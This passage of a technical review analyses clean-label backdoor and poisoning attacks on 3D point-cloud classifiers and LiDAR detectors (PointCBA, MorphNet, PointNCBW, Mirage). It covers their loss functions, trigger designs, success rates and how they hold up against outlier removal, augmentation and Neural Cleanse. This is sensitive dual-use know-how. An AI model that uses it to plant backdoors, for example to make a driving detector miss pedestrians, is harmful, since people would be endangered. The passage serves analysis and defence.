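PointCBA becomes only slightly less effective when the victim rotates shapes at random during training, although exposing the network to tilted tables might be expected to defeat the attack. When Li and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30° about the y axis, the ASR fell from 53.8% to 48.2% on ModelNet10 and from 48.6% to 44.3% on ShapeNetPart. On ModelNet10, the ASR was 54.7% with random scaling and 47.6% with random jitter, a slightly larger drop than the 5% maximum that the main paper gives for jitter and scaling. They attribute the small effect of rotation to larger random rotations also strengthening the trigger, which makes up for the weaker disentanglement, but they don't test this explanation separately.

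However, the defence they tested rotated shapes about only one axis, while the attacker could tilt them about any axis. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that rotation augmentation on images protects against trigger angles within its range but can fail against angles outside it, and sometimes makes those attacks stronger. Gao and colleagues found a similar dependence on range for point clouds, using a 10° rotation as a label-flipping trigger. The ASR was 97.5% when training included random rotations of up to 10°, 11.7% with up to 20°, and 3.4% with the full 360°.

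PointCBA's trigger is the sphere, so augmentation that covers the tilts wouldn't remove it in the same way. But a network trained on tables at every tilt should recognise the poisoned ones more easily, which would push the ASR back towards the 23.8% for no rotation. Augmentation also rotates the sphere along with the table, which changes the sphere's position. How far it moves depends on the centre of rotation, which Li and colleagues don't specify. A 30° turn moves their sphere by about 0.04 if the axis runs through the coordinate origin, and by about 0.33 if it runs through the middle of the cube.

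Later tests give some reason to doubt that full rotation would be enough. In *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025), the label-flipping sphere kept an ASR of 98.95% under random rotations of up to 10° about the z axis, while the rotation trigger's ASR fell to 7.66%. The closest test of the clean-label case used PointNCBW, which also rotates shapes before adding a sphere. When Wei and colleagues applied random rotations of up to 180° in either direction during training, PointNCBW's success rate fell only from 82.1% to 78.2%. PointCBA might not do as well, because PointNCBW also moves individual points, has no 25° limit, and pushes inputs out of a class rather than into one.

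Rotation-invariant networks should be a more serious obstacle. If a network extracts the same features from a shape in every orientation, φ(XA) equals φ(X) and the search has nothing to optimise. The tilt could even hurt the attack. To such a network, a tilted table with a sphere in a fixed position is equivalent to an upright table with the sphere moved by the opposite rotation. The sphere's position would therefore vary across the poisoned tables, the condition that reduced the ASR to 19.9%. Wei and colleagues expect their method to weaken on networks less sensitive to rotation. But none of the four networks that Li and colleagues attacked is rotation-invariant by design, and Wei and colleagues' retest used only PointNet and PointNet++.

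### Removing the sphere or the sample

Outlier removal hurts PointCBA more than the main paper's summary implies. When Li and colleagues applied SOR during training, the ASR was 51.9% with 2 neighbours per point, 49.7% with 10 and 41.1% with 20. The ASR with 20 neighbours was 12.7 points lower than without SOR. They attribute the limited effect of low neighbour counts to the sphere having roughly 30 points that lie close together.

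Gao and colleagues used a stronger filter, which compared each point with its 30 nearest neighbours and always deleted the 100 most isolated points. It reduced the label-flipping ball's ASR on PointNet++ from 100% to 17.2%. The ball had only about 10 points, so at least 21 of each trigger point's 30 neighbours lay outside it. The result suggests that a defender should use more neighbours than the trigger has points, though the defender won't usually know that number. It doesn't show how well the filter would work against PointCBA's larger sphere.

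In that experiment, clean accuracy also fell from 93.2% to 84.4%. A likely cause is that deleting the balls left the network training on ordinary-looking shapes with false labels. The filter alone probably didn't cause the drop, since accuracy stayed at 92.9% when Gao and colleagues applied it to data poisoned with their own warping attack. Deleting PointCBA's spheres would leave tilted tables correctly labeled "table", so a defender could filter aggressively without this drop in accuracy.

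Li and colleagues also tried to remove whole samples. They trained a small classifier on a trusted 20% of ModelNet10, using traditional geometric descriptors instead of learned features, and discarded samples whose labels were implausible according to the classifier. This removed up to 82% of the label-flipped poison but only 14% of PointCBA's, along with up to 24% of the benign data, so the filter was no better than chance at singling out the clean-label poison. One of the descriptors, SHOT, is designed to be insensitive to rotation, so it would describe a tilted table much like an upright one.

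## Hiding the trigger in an adversarial deformation

PointCBA puts the same sphere near every poisoned table, so a reviewer who notices one knows what to look for in the rest. In MorphNet, Tian and colleagues made the trigger part of the shape instead. Their generator deforms each object based on both its shape and the chosen class, so two chairs get different versions of the "bottle" trigger.

### How the generator works

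The generator has two branches. One preserves the shape, and the other introduces the changes that mislead the classifier. A class code sets the target class, so a single generator can cover all 40 classes of ModelNet40. Tian and colleagues stack two of these modules, and the second takes the first's output as its input.

Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, which in outline is

L = L_class + λ L_shape + μ L_isolated

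L_class is small when the clean PointNet assigns the deformed cloud to the chosen class. L_shape is the Chamfer distance from the original cloud, and L_isolated penalises points that stand apart from their neighbours. The basic version of MorphNet uses only the first two losses (μ = 0).

The four-point cloud from earlier shows how different deformations can have the same effect. Suppose a clean network's score for "bottle" depends only on the third entry of the pooled vector, and a value of 0.8 there is enough for the network to predict "bottle". S supplies that entry with z = 0.7, so the generator can raise S by 0.1 without moving the other points. In another cloud, where a different point is highest, the generator would raise that point to 0.8 instead. Both clouds would then have 0.8 in the third entry, though someone comparing them might see no shared pattern.

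The two-branch design makes the change less visible but hardly raises the ASR. Tian and colleagues compared MorphNet with an adapted version of FoldingNet, an existing network that rebuilds clouds by deforming a grid. FoldingNet reached a mean ASR of 81.3%, against 82.4% for MorphNet, but its outputs were further from the originals, with a Chamfer distance of 6.31 against 3.81. A single MorphNet module stayed slightly closer to the original shapes (3.68) but reached an ASR of only 57.4%, and adding a third module didn't help.

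### Which samples the attacker alters

The main experiments poison 30% of the training data across all classes, or about 2,950 of ModelNet40's training shapes. Poisoning 30% of a single class would alter only about 0.75% of the training set on average.

A clean-label attacker keeps the true labels, so the network can learn to associate the "bottle" deformation with the label "bottle" only if the deformation appears on real bottles. The attacker would therefore run bottles through the generator with the code for "bottle", and later run a chair through it with the same code to make the model classify the chair as a bottle. Deforming chairs towards "bottle" while leaving them labeled "chair" would teach the network to ignore the deformation, as adversarial training does. The clean-label image attack in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang,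 Li and colleagues, 2024) also pushes each poisoned sample towards its own true class, as the attacker here would do with bottles.

If MorphNet works this way, a network that labels data automatically should also accept the poisoned samples. Only shapes deformed towards another class would put the network at risk.

This is the reverse of PointCBA, which makes tables harder to recognise. A bottle pushed further towards "bottle" is easier to recognise, so once the network has learned to recognise bottles, 1 − p is small and training does little to strengthen the trigger. But a network trained on clean data would already treat the deformation as evidence for "bottle", so the poison only has to reinforce an existing tendency. The very high poison rate probably helps, because the network trains on many deformed bottles early on, when 1 − p is still large.

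### Triggers that differ for every sample

MorphNet's trigger is harder to use than a fixed ball because the attacker must intercept the cloud after the sensor captures it, run the generator and pass on the result. An attacker could not bend a real chair by the right amount at the right points, so the attack suits files better than physical scenes.

Defenders have no single pattern to search for. Neural Cleanse, a defence developed for images, checks whether one class is unusually easy to reach by applying the same small perturbation to every input. If an attacker poisons every class, none should stand out. When Tian and colleagues poisoned only one class, the model's anomaly index still stayed below 2, the level at which the method flags a model. They suggest this is because no universal perturbation fits a trigger that changes with each sample.

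Later label-flipping attacks also vary the trigger from sample to sample. Gao and colleagues randomize their warp's settings, so two poisoned shapes rarely receive similar transformations. In iBA, the variation comes from reconstruction errors. The points of a rebuilt cloud no longer correspond one-to-one with those of the original, which makes it hard to adjust the trigger's strength. Bian and colleagues therefore use spherical harmonics to approximate a smooth deformation between the two clouds. Unlike MorphNet, neither attack searches for a change that already fools a clean classifier.

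### Success before and after outlier removal

Tian and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over every choice of target class. They then repeat the test, applying statistical outlier removal (SOR) to each cloud before passing it to the model.

| Dataset | Version | Mean ASR | Mean ASR after SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | Two losses | 82.4% | 5.6% |
| ModelNet40 | Three losses | 62.8% | 17.7% |
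| ShapeNetCore v2 | Two losses | 76.7% | 4.8% |
| ShapeNetCore v2 | Three losses | 57.2% | 15.1% |

The paper also gives the 17.7% as 17.1% in one place. Correctly recognised target-class inputs could account for 2.5% on ModelNet40 if the count includes them, so very little of the basic attack survives this filter. Adding the third loss roughly triples the attack's success rate after filtering, but lowers it by about 20 percentage points when the victim doesn't filter.

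The basic version evidently relies on points away from the surface. This suits PointNet, because a single point in an unusual place can set the maximum for a feature on its own. It is less suited to hiding the trigger in fine detail, because stray points are relatively easy to see in a cloud.

*LG-GAN* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar generator that takes a cloud and a class code, but to fool classifiers that are already trained, without poisoning. The paper had already explained that a Chamfer loss allows stray points because it ignores where each point started. If a point moves 0.8 from where it started and ends up 0.3 from the nearest part of the original shape, its own term is 0.8² = 0.64 in a point-to-point loss but only 0.3² = 0.09 in the Chamfer distance.

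When the victim used DUP-Net, which combines SOR with a network that fills in missing points, LG-GAN succeeded 13.9% of the time with a Chamfer loss and 72.0% with a point-to-point loss. Adding a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated patches from clean ones, raised the success rate to 84.8%. Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggests that replacing the Chamfer loss might have protected MorphNet better than adding a third loss, although they measured success on the network that LG-GAN was trained to fool.

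### Visibility, other networks and augmentation

The weight λ controls how strongly the generator has to preserve the shape. The basic version gave these results on ModelNet40:

| λ | Mean ASR | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.6% | 2.12 |
| 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.28 |
| 0.02 | 82.4% | 3.81 |
| 0.01 | 83.1% | 6.37 |

Lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.02, the value Tian and colleagues chose, raised ASR by 25 points and increased the distance slightly. Halving λ to 0.01 raised ASR by only another 0.7 points but increased the distance by two thirds. An attacker who wanted to keep the distance near 2 would have to accept an ASR of about 40%, even at this poison rate.

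On five target classes, MorphNet's ASR averaged 75.5%, ranging from 58.6% for "bottle" to 86.3% for "airplane". The adapted image and video methods averaged 11.7% and 18.3%. MorphNet also changed the shapes less, with a Chamfer distance of 3.81 against their 7.12 and 8.06. But its ASR advantage nearly vanished after SOR, which left MorphNet at 5.4% and the two baselines at 3.2% and 3.3%. When Tian and colleagues added the isolated-point loss to the video method, it reached 5.6% after SOR, about the same as the basic MorphNet. MorphNet with the third loss reached 15.0%.

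They also used a generator trained against PointNet to poison other networks. The mean ASR was 49.9% on PointNet++ and 42.4% on DGCNN, and it fell to 39.1% and 32.5% with the third loss. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in these tests. It fell noticeably, by about one point, only when the poison rate reached 50%.

Data augmentation during the victim's training weakened the basic attack less than SOR did. Rotating each shape to one of 24 axis-aligned orientations reduced the mean ASR from 82.4% to 58.1%. Random scaling and jitter reduced it to 73.3%, and all three together reduced it to 53.9%. Tian and colleagues conclude that augmentation isn't a good defence. That seems fair for augmentation alone, but a victim who also filtered outliers would be much safer.

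### The unpoisoned-model control

A more basic problem is that all of these success rates, including the 82.4%, might overstate what the poisoning achieved. The generator is trained to fool a clean PointNet, so its outputs might also fool a victim's network trained without any poison.

The unpoisoned-model control would test this directly, with a network that has the victim's architecture and training procedure but new initial weights. If the poisoned model classifies 82% of the deformed test shapes as the target class and the unpoisoned model classifies 20% that way, the poison added 62 percentage points. The clean PointNet that guided the generator can't be the control, because the generator learned to fool that particular set of weights.

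Tian and colleagues compare MorphNet with other poisoning attacks and check that clean accuracy holds up, but their published results don't include this control. They refer readers to the supplement for detailed clean accuracy, fuller SOR results and more pictures, none of which would replace it. Their test of different poison rates helps a little, because the ASR rises with the poison rate and should stay roughly flat if the poison did nothing. But measuring the size of the effect requires the ASR at a poison rate of zero, which is the missing control.

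Without it, the best available evidence comes from attacks on clean networks. LG-GAN is the closest comparison because Zhou and colleagues also trained their generator against PointNet on ModelNet40, targeted chosen classes and used 2,048 points per shape.

| Network under attack | MorphNet, with poisoning | LG-GAN with Chamfer loss, no poisoning | Full LG-GAN, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.4% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
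| PointNet++ | 49.9% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| DGCNN | 42.4% | 5.8% | 14.5% |

LG-GAN's generator was trained to fool PointNet, so its two PointNet figures aren't a control. The PointNet++ and DGCNN rows favour MorphNet. If MorphNet's deformations fool clean networks about as often as LG-GAN's do, poisoning accounts for most of its success on those two networks, perhaps 30 to 45 points. That is a big assumption, since the generators differ and may not deform shapes by the same amount.

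The 82.4% on PointNet is harder to judge because the victim has the same architecture as the network that guided the generator. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), clouds that fooled one PointNet rarely made another, with different starting weights, predict the intended class. The second PointNet gave any wrong answer on only 5.5% of clouds with slightly shifted points, but on 48.3% of clouds with three added clusters. The shifted clouds came from a search for the smallest change that worked, which leaves little margin for a different network. MorphNet moves points further than it needs to, and some end up well off the surface, so it may transfer better than the 5.5% suggests.

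Other early results also showed little transfer. In *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations* (2022), attacks crafted on PointNet reached the intended class on other clean networks at most 1.4% of the time. More recent attacks have much higher success rates. The strongest method in *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack via Spectral-aware Admix* (2024), also crafted on PointNet, succeeded on 82.8% of inputs against a clean PointNet++ and 64.3% against a clean DGCNN. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) reports rates above 70% on two versions of PointNet++, and its attack succeeds more often when larger changes are allowed. These newer rates may count any wrong answer as a success, in which case the rates for a chosen class would be lower. They don't show that MorphNet's generator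 transfers well, but we can no longer safely assume that point-cloud attacks fail on other clean networks.

Huang and colleagues ran the missing control for images by testing triggers on an unpoisoned model as well as a poisoned one. They call a trigger "positive" if it already moves a clean classifier towards the target class, and "neutral" if it has no effect until a model has learned it. MorphNet's trigger is positive by this definition, whereas a ball should be close to neutral. In a label-flipping test on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the unpoisoned model assigned 0.5% of inputs with a small patch to the target class, and the poisoned model assigned 99.9%. For a positive trigger, the rates were 74.8% and 99.9%. Poisoning therefore raised the success rate by about 99 percentage points for the patch and 25 for the positive trigger.

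Their other tests vary the network that generates the positive trigger, while the victim is always the image network PreResNet18:

| Network that generates the trigger | Unpoisoned victim | Victim with 1% poison | Victim with 10% clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% | 92.2% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% | 74.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% | 60.4% |

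The first two columns of results come from one experiment, in which poisoning added 34 points on average. It added the least (21 points) when the generator and victim shared an architecture, as they do in MorphNet's 82.4% result. The last column comes from a separate experiment that allowed a larger perturbation, about 0.05 instead of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming both experiments used CIFAR-10, the clean-label poison added between 17 and 34 points. Even this range is probably too high, since the larger perturbation would also have fooled the unpoisoned model more often.

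These proportions may not carry over to point clouds, where adversarial examples have usually transferred less well, but they show that a high ASR from an optimised trigger isn't enough to determine how much the poison contributed. The control also measures only a net effect across many inputs, so it can't be used to determine why the model misclassified any particular one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in image models that do contain a backdoor. An adversarial attack may push an input into the target class through the backdoor or through an unrelated weakness, and the two can't be distinguished from the attack's success alone.

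MorphNet's 82.4% is therefore best read as the combined effect of an adversarial deformation and a backdoor. The poison very likely contributes something, and the comparison with LG-GAN suggests it contributes a good deal on PointNet++ and DGCNN, but the published results don't establish how much it contributes on PointNet. The size of that contribution determines whether inspecting the training data is worthwhile for a defender. Removing every poisoned shape would remove the backdoor, but the model would still misclassify any deformed inputs that fool a clean network. The same clean-network control matters for the optimised point clusters that *Mirage* uses against LiDAR detectors.

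## Feature collision and triggers that suppress a class

PointCBA moves a table's features away from those of other tables but doesn't specify where they should end up. Feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues used on images, moves them to match the features of a different class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists the two ideas as separate routes to a clean-label backdoor. PointCBA's objective can give two moves the same value even when only one makes the table hard to recognise. Collision avoids this weakness because, if a sample's features exactly match those of a keyboard, the network's last layer has to give it the keyboard's scores.

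The drawback is that the match holds only for the network the attacker used to compute the features. Zhu pointed out, in work on images, that two samples can be close in one network's feature space and far apart in another's.

The main method that uses feature collision on point clouds is PointNCBW, which Wei and colleagues designed for dataset owners. An owner who releases a dataset for research only may want to know whether a company has trained a commercial model on it, but can usually only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The owner can plant a backdoor in the dataset before releasing it, then check whether the suspect model has the same backdoor. This is called dataset ownership verification, and the planted backdoor is called a watermark. Planting it is technically still poisoning, and an attacker could do the same thing.

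PointNCBW also reverses the usual role of the trigger. In PointCBA, every poisoned sample is a table, so the sphere becomes evidence for "table". If the target class is "keyboard", Wei and colleagues instead take samples from every other class, move their features towards those of keyboards, add a small sphere, and keep the true labels. The network trains on objects that resemble keyboards but have a sphere and are never labeled "keyboard", so it learns that the sphere means "not a keyboard". They call this a negative trigger. Since the poisoned samples come from many classes, the size of the target class no longer limits how many there can be.

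### Rotating the shape, then shifting its points

The owner first trains a surrogate network and picks a reference set T of ordinary keyboards. For each sample X chosen from the other classes, the first step looks for the rotation that brings its features closest to theirs:

minimise over θ: (1/|T|) Σ ‖ φ(X A(θ)) − φ(t) ‖

The sum runs over the keyboards t in T, φ gives the surrogate's features, and A(θ) is the rotation matrix for three angles θ. This search is similar to PointCBA's, but it reverses the sign, uses a different class as the reference, and has no 25° limit.

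The second step keeps the best rotation, θ*, and moves individual points by a table of offsets Δ:

minimise over Δ: (1/|T|) Σ ‖ φ(X A(θ*) + Δ) − φ(t) ‖ + η‖Δ‖

The first term still pulls the features towards the keyboards. The second penalises large shifts, and a larger η keeps the points closer to where they were. The search also uses momentum, so each update includes the directions of earlier ones. Wei and colleagues added it to stop the shifts from fitting the surrogate too closely. Finally, a sphere of 50 points replaces about 5% of the cloud, always at the same position.

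Wei and colleagues describe the rotations as subtle, which is hard to reconcile with a search that can start from any orientation. Their Chamfer figures don't show whether the rotations are subtle, because they compare the rotated shape before and after the point shifts and so exclude the rotation itself. The label should stay correct even after a large rotation, since turning a bottle on its side doesn't change its class.

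### How the network learns "not a keyboard"

The softmax calculation used earlier for ordinary triggers also explains the negative trigger. Suppose a bottle has features so close to a keyboard's that the network gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.85, "bottle" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. The sphere's weight for "bottle" then gets an upward push of 0.90, and its weight for "keyboard" a downward push of 0.85.

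The upward push goes to different classes, because one sample may be a lamp and the next a chair. If the samples are spread evenly over the other 39 classes of ModelNet40, the average push towards each is only about 0.02, while the push against "keyboard" stays at 0.85. Training therefore has a large error to correct, as it would with a flipped label, even though every label is correct.

By the same calculation, the sphere should do almost nothing without the collision. A network that easily recognises a bottle might give "keyboard" a probability of 0.001, so the push against "keyboard" is also 0.001. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding the sphere to unaltered shapes, and the resulting models misclassified 0% of the keyboards that had a sphere.

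A negative trigger suppresses one class but doesn't let the attacker choose which class the model predicts instead. Suppose a model scores a keyboard 9 for "keyboard", 5 for "laptop" and 4 for "table", and adding a sphere as the trigger lowers the "keyboard" score by 6. The model then predicts "laptop", but it might call another keyboard a table if "table" had the second-highest score. A bottle's "keyboard" score is already low, so the model should still call it a bottle when the sphere is added.

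Wei and colleagues evaluate PointNCBW by its watermark success rate (WSR), the share of triggered target-class inputs that the model assigns to any other class. An attack success rate (ASR) is different because it counts only the inputs assigned to one chosen class. If the target class is keyboard, for example, a model can reach a WSR of 100% even when it spreads the triggered keyboards over ten other classes.

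Wei and colleagues argue that PointNCBW would be a minor threat if misused, because its trigger doesn't control which wrong label the model gives. But the threat depends on the target class, since someone who wanted a vehicle's classifier to miss pedestrians would have little reason to care how it labeled them instead.

### Most of the effect comes from rotation

Poisoning 1% of ModelNet40's training shapes (about 98 of 9,843) gave a WSR of 82.1% on PointNet and 85.6% on PointNet++, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 and 0.7 points. The WSR was higher on ShapeNetPart (93.1% and 97.6%) and on PartNet (86.2% and 88.4%), which had 24 categories in these tests. The choice of target class made little difference, since five other ModelNet40 classes gave WSRs between 79.5% and 83.2% on PointNet.

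Wei and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn. They used PointNet as the surrogate throughout and trained four kinds of network on the resulting data. One of these, PointASNL, is a later design meant to handle noisy points better.

| Change before adding the sphere | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointASNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Point shifts only | 18.4% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 10.6% |
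| Rotation only | 78.8% | 80.2% | 62.1% | 90.1% |
| Both, without momentum | 81.3% | 80.4% | 62.4% | 93.2% |
| Both, with momentum | 82.1% | 81.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% |

Rotation accounts for nearly all of the effect, and adding the point shifts gains between 1.2 and 5.7 percentage points. The shifts alone have some effect on PointNet but hardly any on DGCNN, which fits Zhu's warning about collisions computed in a single feature space. Rotation transfers far better between the two models, possibly because both use max-pooling.

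A more thorough rotation search also raised the WSR. With the standard η, the WSR on PointNet was 58.0% with 15 random starting points and 82.1% with 30. Lowering η from 50 to 10 raised the WSR further, to 86.2%, but tripled the Chamfer distance from 0.004 to 0.012. Wei and colleagues also found that the WSR rose as the distance in feature space between the altered samples and the target class shrank.

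The attack reached only 33.9% on PointNet and 36.5% on PointNet++ when it used a large spherical patch, with its position optimised, to bring the features closer instead of rotating the shape and shifting its points. The choice of trigger seems to matter less. A cube in place of the sphere gave 83.0%, a sphere with twice the radius 85.1%, and a sphere of only 20 points 80.4%.

### Success on other networks

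An owner doesn't know which network a company will train, so the watermark has to work on networks other than the surrogate. This table gives the WSR on ModelNet40 for every combination of four networks:

| Surrogate | PointNet trained on the data | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointASNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.1% | 81.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% |
| PointNet++ | 81.4% | 92.4% | 64.8% | 100% |
| DGCNN | 72.4% | 79.3% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
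| PointASNL | 95.2% | 100% | 68.9% | 100% |

The average is 90.7% when the surrogate and target networks match and 82.5% when they don't. PointCBA drops by a similar number of percentage points when the networks differ, but from a much lower level. DGCNN is the hardest network to watermark using a different surrogate, but PointASNL produces a stronger watermark for PointNet than PointNet itself does.

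The WSR for PointNet++ is 85.6% in the main comparison, but here it is 92.4% with PointNet++ as its own surrogate and 81.4% with PointNet as the surrogate. Random variation between training runs might explain some of this discrepancy, so differences of a few points between cells are weak evidence of a real effect.

All of these models trained from scratch. When Wei and colleagues started from a PointNet that they had already trained on another dataset, then continued training it on the watermarked ModelNet40, the WSR fell to 61.3% with ShapeNetPart as the first dataset and 53.1% with PartNet. Using only a quarter of ModelNet40 in the second stage reduced it to 38.1% and 25.1%. (Their text says that PartNet gave the higher rate, but their table shows the opposite.)

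### Attempts to remove the watermark

A company that suspects a watermark may try to get rid of it, and the same measures would serve an innocent user who wanted to clean poisoned data. Wei and colleagues tried several with PointNet and ModelNet40:

| Measure | WSR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Random rotation during training | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Random noise during training | 79.4% | 88.4% |
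| Outlier removal | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Further training on benign data | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| Adaptive rotation | 75.6% | 88.5% |

Outlier removal compared each point with its 20 nearest neighbours, far fewer than the sphere's 50 points, so it had little chance of working. A filter that used more than 50 neighbours would be a harder test. In *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, a filter with 65 neighbours cut the ASR of the label-flipping sphere on DGCNN to about 51%, which suggests that using more neighbours would weaken PointNCBW without eliminating it.

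Wei and colleagues trained the model for another 200 passes over a benign fifth of the data. This had little effect, which isn't surprising because the benign shapes have no spheres, so nothing in them contradicts the rule that a sphere means "not a keyboard".

In the adaptive test, the user knows how PointNCBW works but not the target class, the trigger or which samples the owner altered. Every ten passes, the user rotates each training shape to move its features as far as possible from their current position, to try to break up the collision. This was the most effective measure, but it lowered the WSR by only 6.5 points.

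An informed user could also insert small spheres at random positions in many training shapes, including real keyboards, and leave the labels alone. Some of those keyboards would directly contradict the watermark. Wei and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, so the 75.6% doesn't establish how well the watermark would survive a determined attempt to remove it.

The method is limited by its dependence on networks that are sensitive to rotation. Wei and colleagues also worked only with digital shapes, and they note that verification in a real scene may be harder because the trigger's position and size may not be ideal.

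### The ownership test

To check a suspect model, the owner records the model's probability of "keyboard" for each of m keyboards, both without the sphere (P_b) and with it (P_v). The owner then runs a paired t-test to check whether the average drop, P_b − P_v, is significantly larger than a margin τ. Wei and colleagues set τ to 0.2.

| Model and trigger | Average drop, PointNet | Average drop, PointNet++ | p-value |
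|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked model, owner's sphere | 0.87 | 0.88 | 10⁻⁵⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Watermarked model, different trigger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Clean model, owner's sphere | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The last row is a control with an unpoisoned model, which is missing for MorphNet. It shows that the sphere alone hardly affects a clean network, so nearly all of the 0.87 comes from the poison.

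The margin τ is necessary because even a tiny drop can be statistically significant. With τ = 0, the test wrongly flagged the clean PointNet, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. The p-value rose to 0.47 at τ = 0.05 and to 1.0 at τ = 0.10.

A WSR far below 100% can still be conclusive, because an innocent model misclassifies almost no keyboards when the owner adds the sphere. Wei and colleagues express this as an inequality. The owner can reject the hypothesis of innocence if

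√(m − 1) · (W + ζ − τ − 1) − t_α · √(W − W²) > 0

W is the WSR, ζ is a probability that P_b always exceeds, and t_α is the critical value of the t-distribution for the chosen significance level. Suppose the owner tests 100 keyboards, the model is always more than 95% confident without the sphere, τ is 0.2, and the model misclassifies 40% of the keyboards with the sphere. At the 5% level, t_α is about 1.66, and the left side is

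9.95 × (0.40 + 0.95 − 0.20 − 1) − 1.66 × √0.24 = 1.49 − 0.81 = 0.68

This is above zero, so a WSR of 40% is enough. With 100 keyboards, the lowest WSR that passes is about 33%. With only 20 keyboards, 40% would fail, because the left side would be about −0.19.

The inequality is better as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee. Its proof replaces the probability 1 − P_v with a count of misclassified samples, as if the model lost all confidence in "keyboard" on each one. Suppose the model gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.96 on every clean sample. Adding the sphere lowers this to 0.48 on 40 of the 100 keyboards, with another class at 0.52, and leaves it at 0.96 on the rest. The WSR is still 40%, but the average drop is only 0.192, which is below τ, so the actual t-test would not reject innocence.

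The approximation can also miss results that are significant under the t-test. The weakest transfer-learning result had a WSR of 25.1%, too low to pass the inequality with 100 keyboards, but Wei and colleagues report a p-value of 10⁻⁸ for it. The t-test uses the model's probabilities, so it also detects keyboards on which the model becomes less confident without changing its answer.

The tiny p-values reflect the chance of picking an unusual set of keyboards, but an owner making an accusation needs to know how often a clean model would show such a large drop. Estimating that would require many clean models, trained on different data and in different ways. The small drops on the clean control models are encouraging, but they don't justify reading 10⁻⁵⁷ as the probability of a false accusation.

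### Criticisms and related methods

Any watermark of this kind also leaves a working backdoor in legitimate users' models. *HoneyImage* (2025) criticises backdoor watermarks for this, and *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that covers PointNCBW, also notes that such watermarks introduce misclassifications. Wei and colleagues concede the problem and leave a harmless method for point clouds to future work.

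Similar tests have since appeared for other kinds of data. *X-Mark* (2026) uses the same difference in confidence, P_b − P_v, for medical images, though its watermark pushes images towards a chosen label. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) studies contrastive learning, which trains networks on unlabeled data. The owner marks samples from one class and later adds the trigger to samples from the other classes.

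An owner could also try to make the data useless for training. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* with a method they also call feature collision, though they use the term differently. They alter the training shapes so that features within each class move closer together and features of different classes move apart. The alterations then predict the label so well that the network largely ignores the real shapes. The method uses no trigger. It reduced PointNet's accuracy on unaltered ModelNet40 test shapes from 90.7% to 27.7%, or to 75.7% when the victim used a defence designed for point clouds. Wei and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for public datasets because it usually requires altering every sample, which also ruins the data for authorised users.

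A targeted attack by feature collision would have to alter samples that carry the target label. If the method that Saha and colleagues developed for images were applied to point clouds, the attacker would alter a table until its features resembled those of a chair with a sphere, and keep the label "table". The network would then tend to classify chairs with spheres as tables, but the attack might not work on lamps, because the collision involved only chairs.

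PointCBA-S, the successor to PointCBA, may use targeted feature collision. *STONE* cites it as *Point Clean-label Backdoor Attack for Specific Classes via Feature Entanglement* (2025). The title and the restriction to particular source classes would both fit a collision with one of those classes. However, *STONE* doesn't explain the mechanism or give a success rate, so its description is only weak evidence that targeted feature collision works on point clouds.

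## Clean-label poisoning of LiDAR object detectors

The attacks described so far target networks that receive one object and return one label. A LiDAR detector for driving receives a scan of a whole street, with about 100,000 points, and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, position, size, heading and confidence score between 0 and 1. Most published backdoors against these detectors rely on false annotations. *Mirage*, which Ziba Parsons and Ang Li released in June 2026, is by their account the first clean-label attack on an ordinary LiDAR detector. The only other clean-label attack on LiDAR detection appears to be BadMDA, which targets vehicles that share sensor data.

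### From one object to a street scene

An object in a LiDAR scan has fewer points the farther away it is, because the scanner's beams spread out. Doubling the distance cuts the number of points to about a quarter. A CAD chair, by contrast, has 1,024 points whatever its size. Pedestrians and cyclists are small, so they return few points even at moderate range. A trigger with a fixed number of points can therefore have more points than the object it is attached to, whereas PointCBA's sphere never made up more than about 5% of a shape's points.

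Detectors also pool their points differently from PointNet, which takes one maximum over the whole cloud. PointPillars, the main victim in *Mirage*, divides the ground into square cells and applies a small PointNet to the column of points above each cell, called a pillar. This produces a flat grid of vectors, like an image of the street from above, and ordinary image layers then predict the boxes. SECOND, the other victim, divides the space by height as well as along the ground, and applies 3D convolutions to the resulting blocks, called voxels, before flattening the result.

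The four-point cloud shows how pillars and voxels differ. Suppose h again returns the coordinates and each cell is half a unit wide. P and S share a pillar, while Q and R have one each. The shared pillar pools to (0.3, 0.4, 0.7). Adding the trigger point (0.2, 0.1, 1.0) changes this to (0.3, 0.4, 1.0) and does not affect the other two pillars. If the cells are also half a unit high, P, S and the trigger point fall into three separate voxels, one above another. The voxel grid preserves this vertical arrangement, most of which is lost in the pillar.

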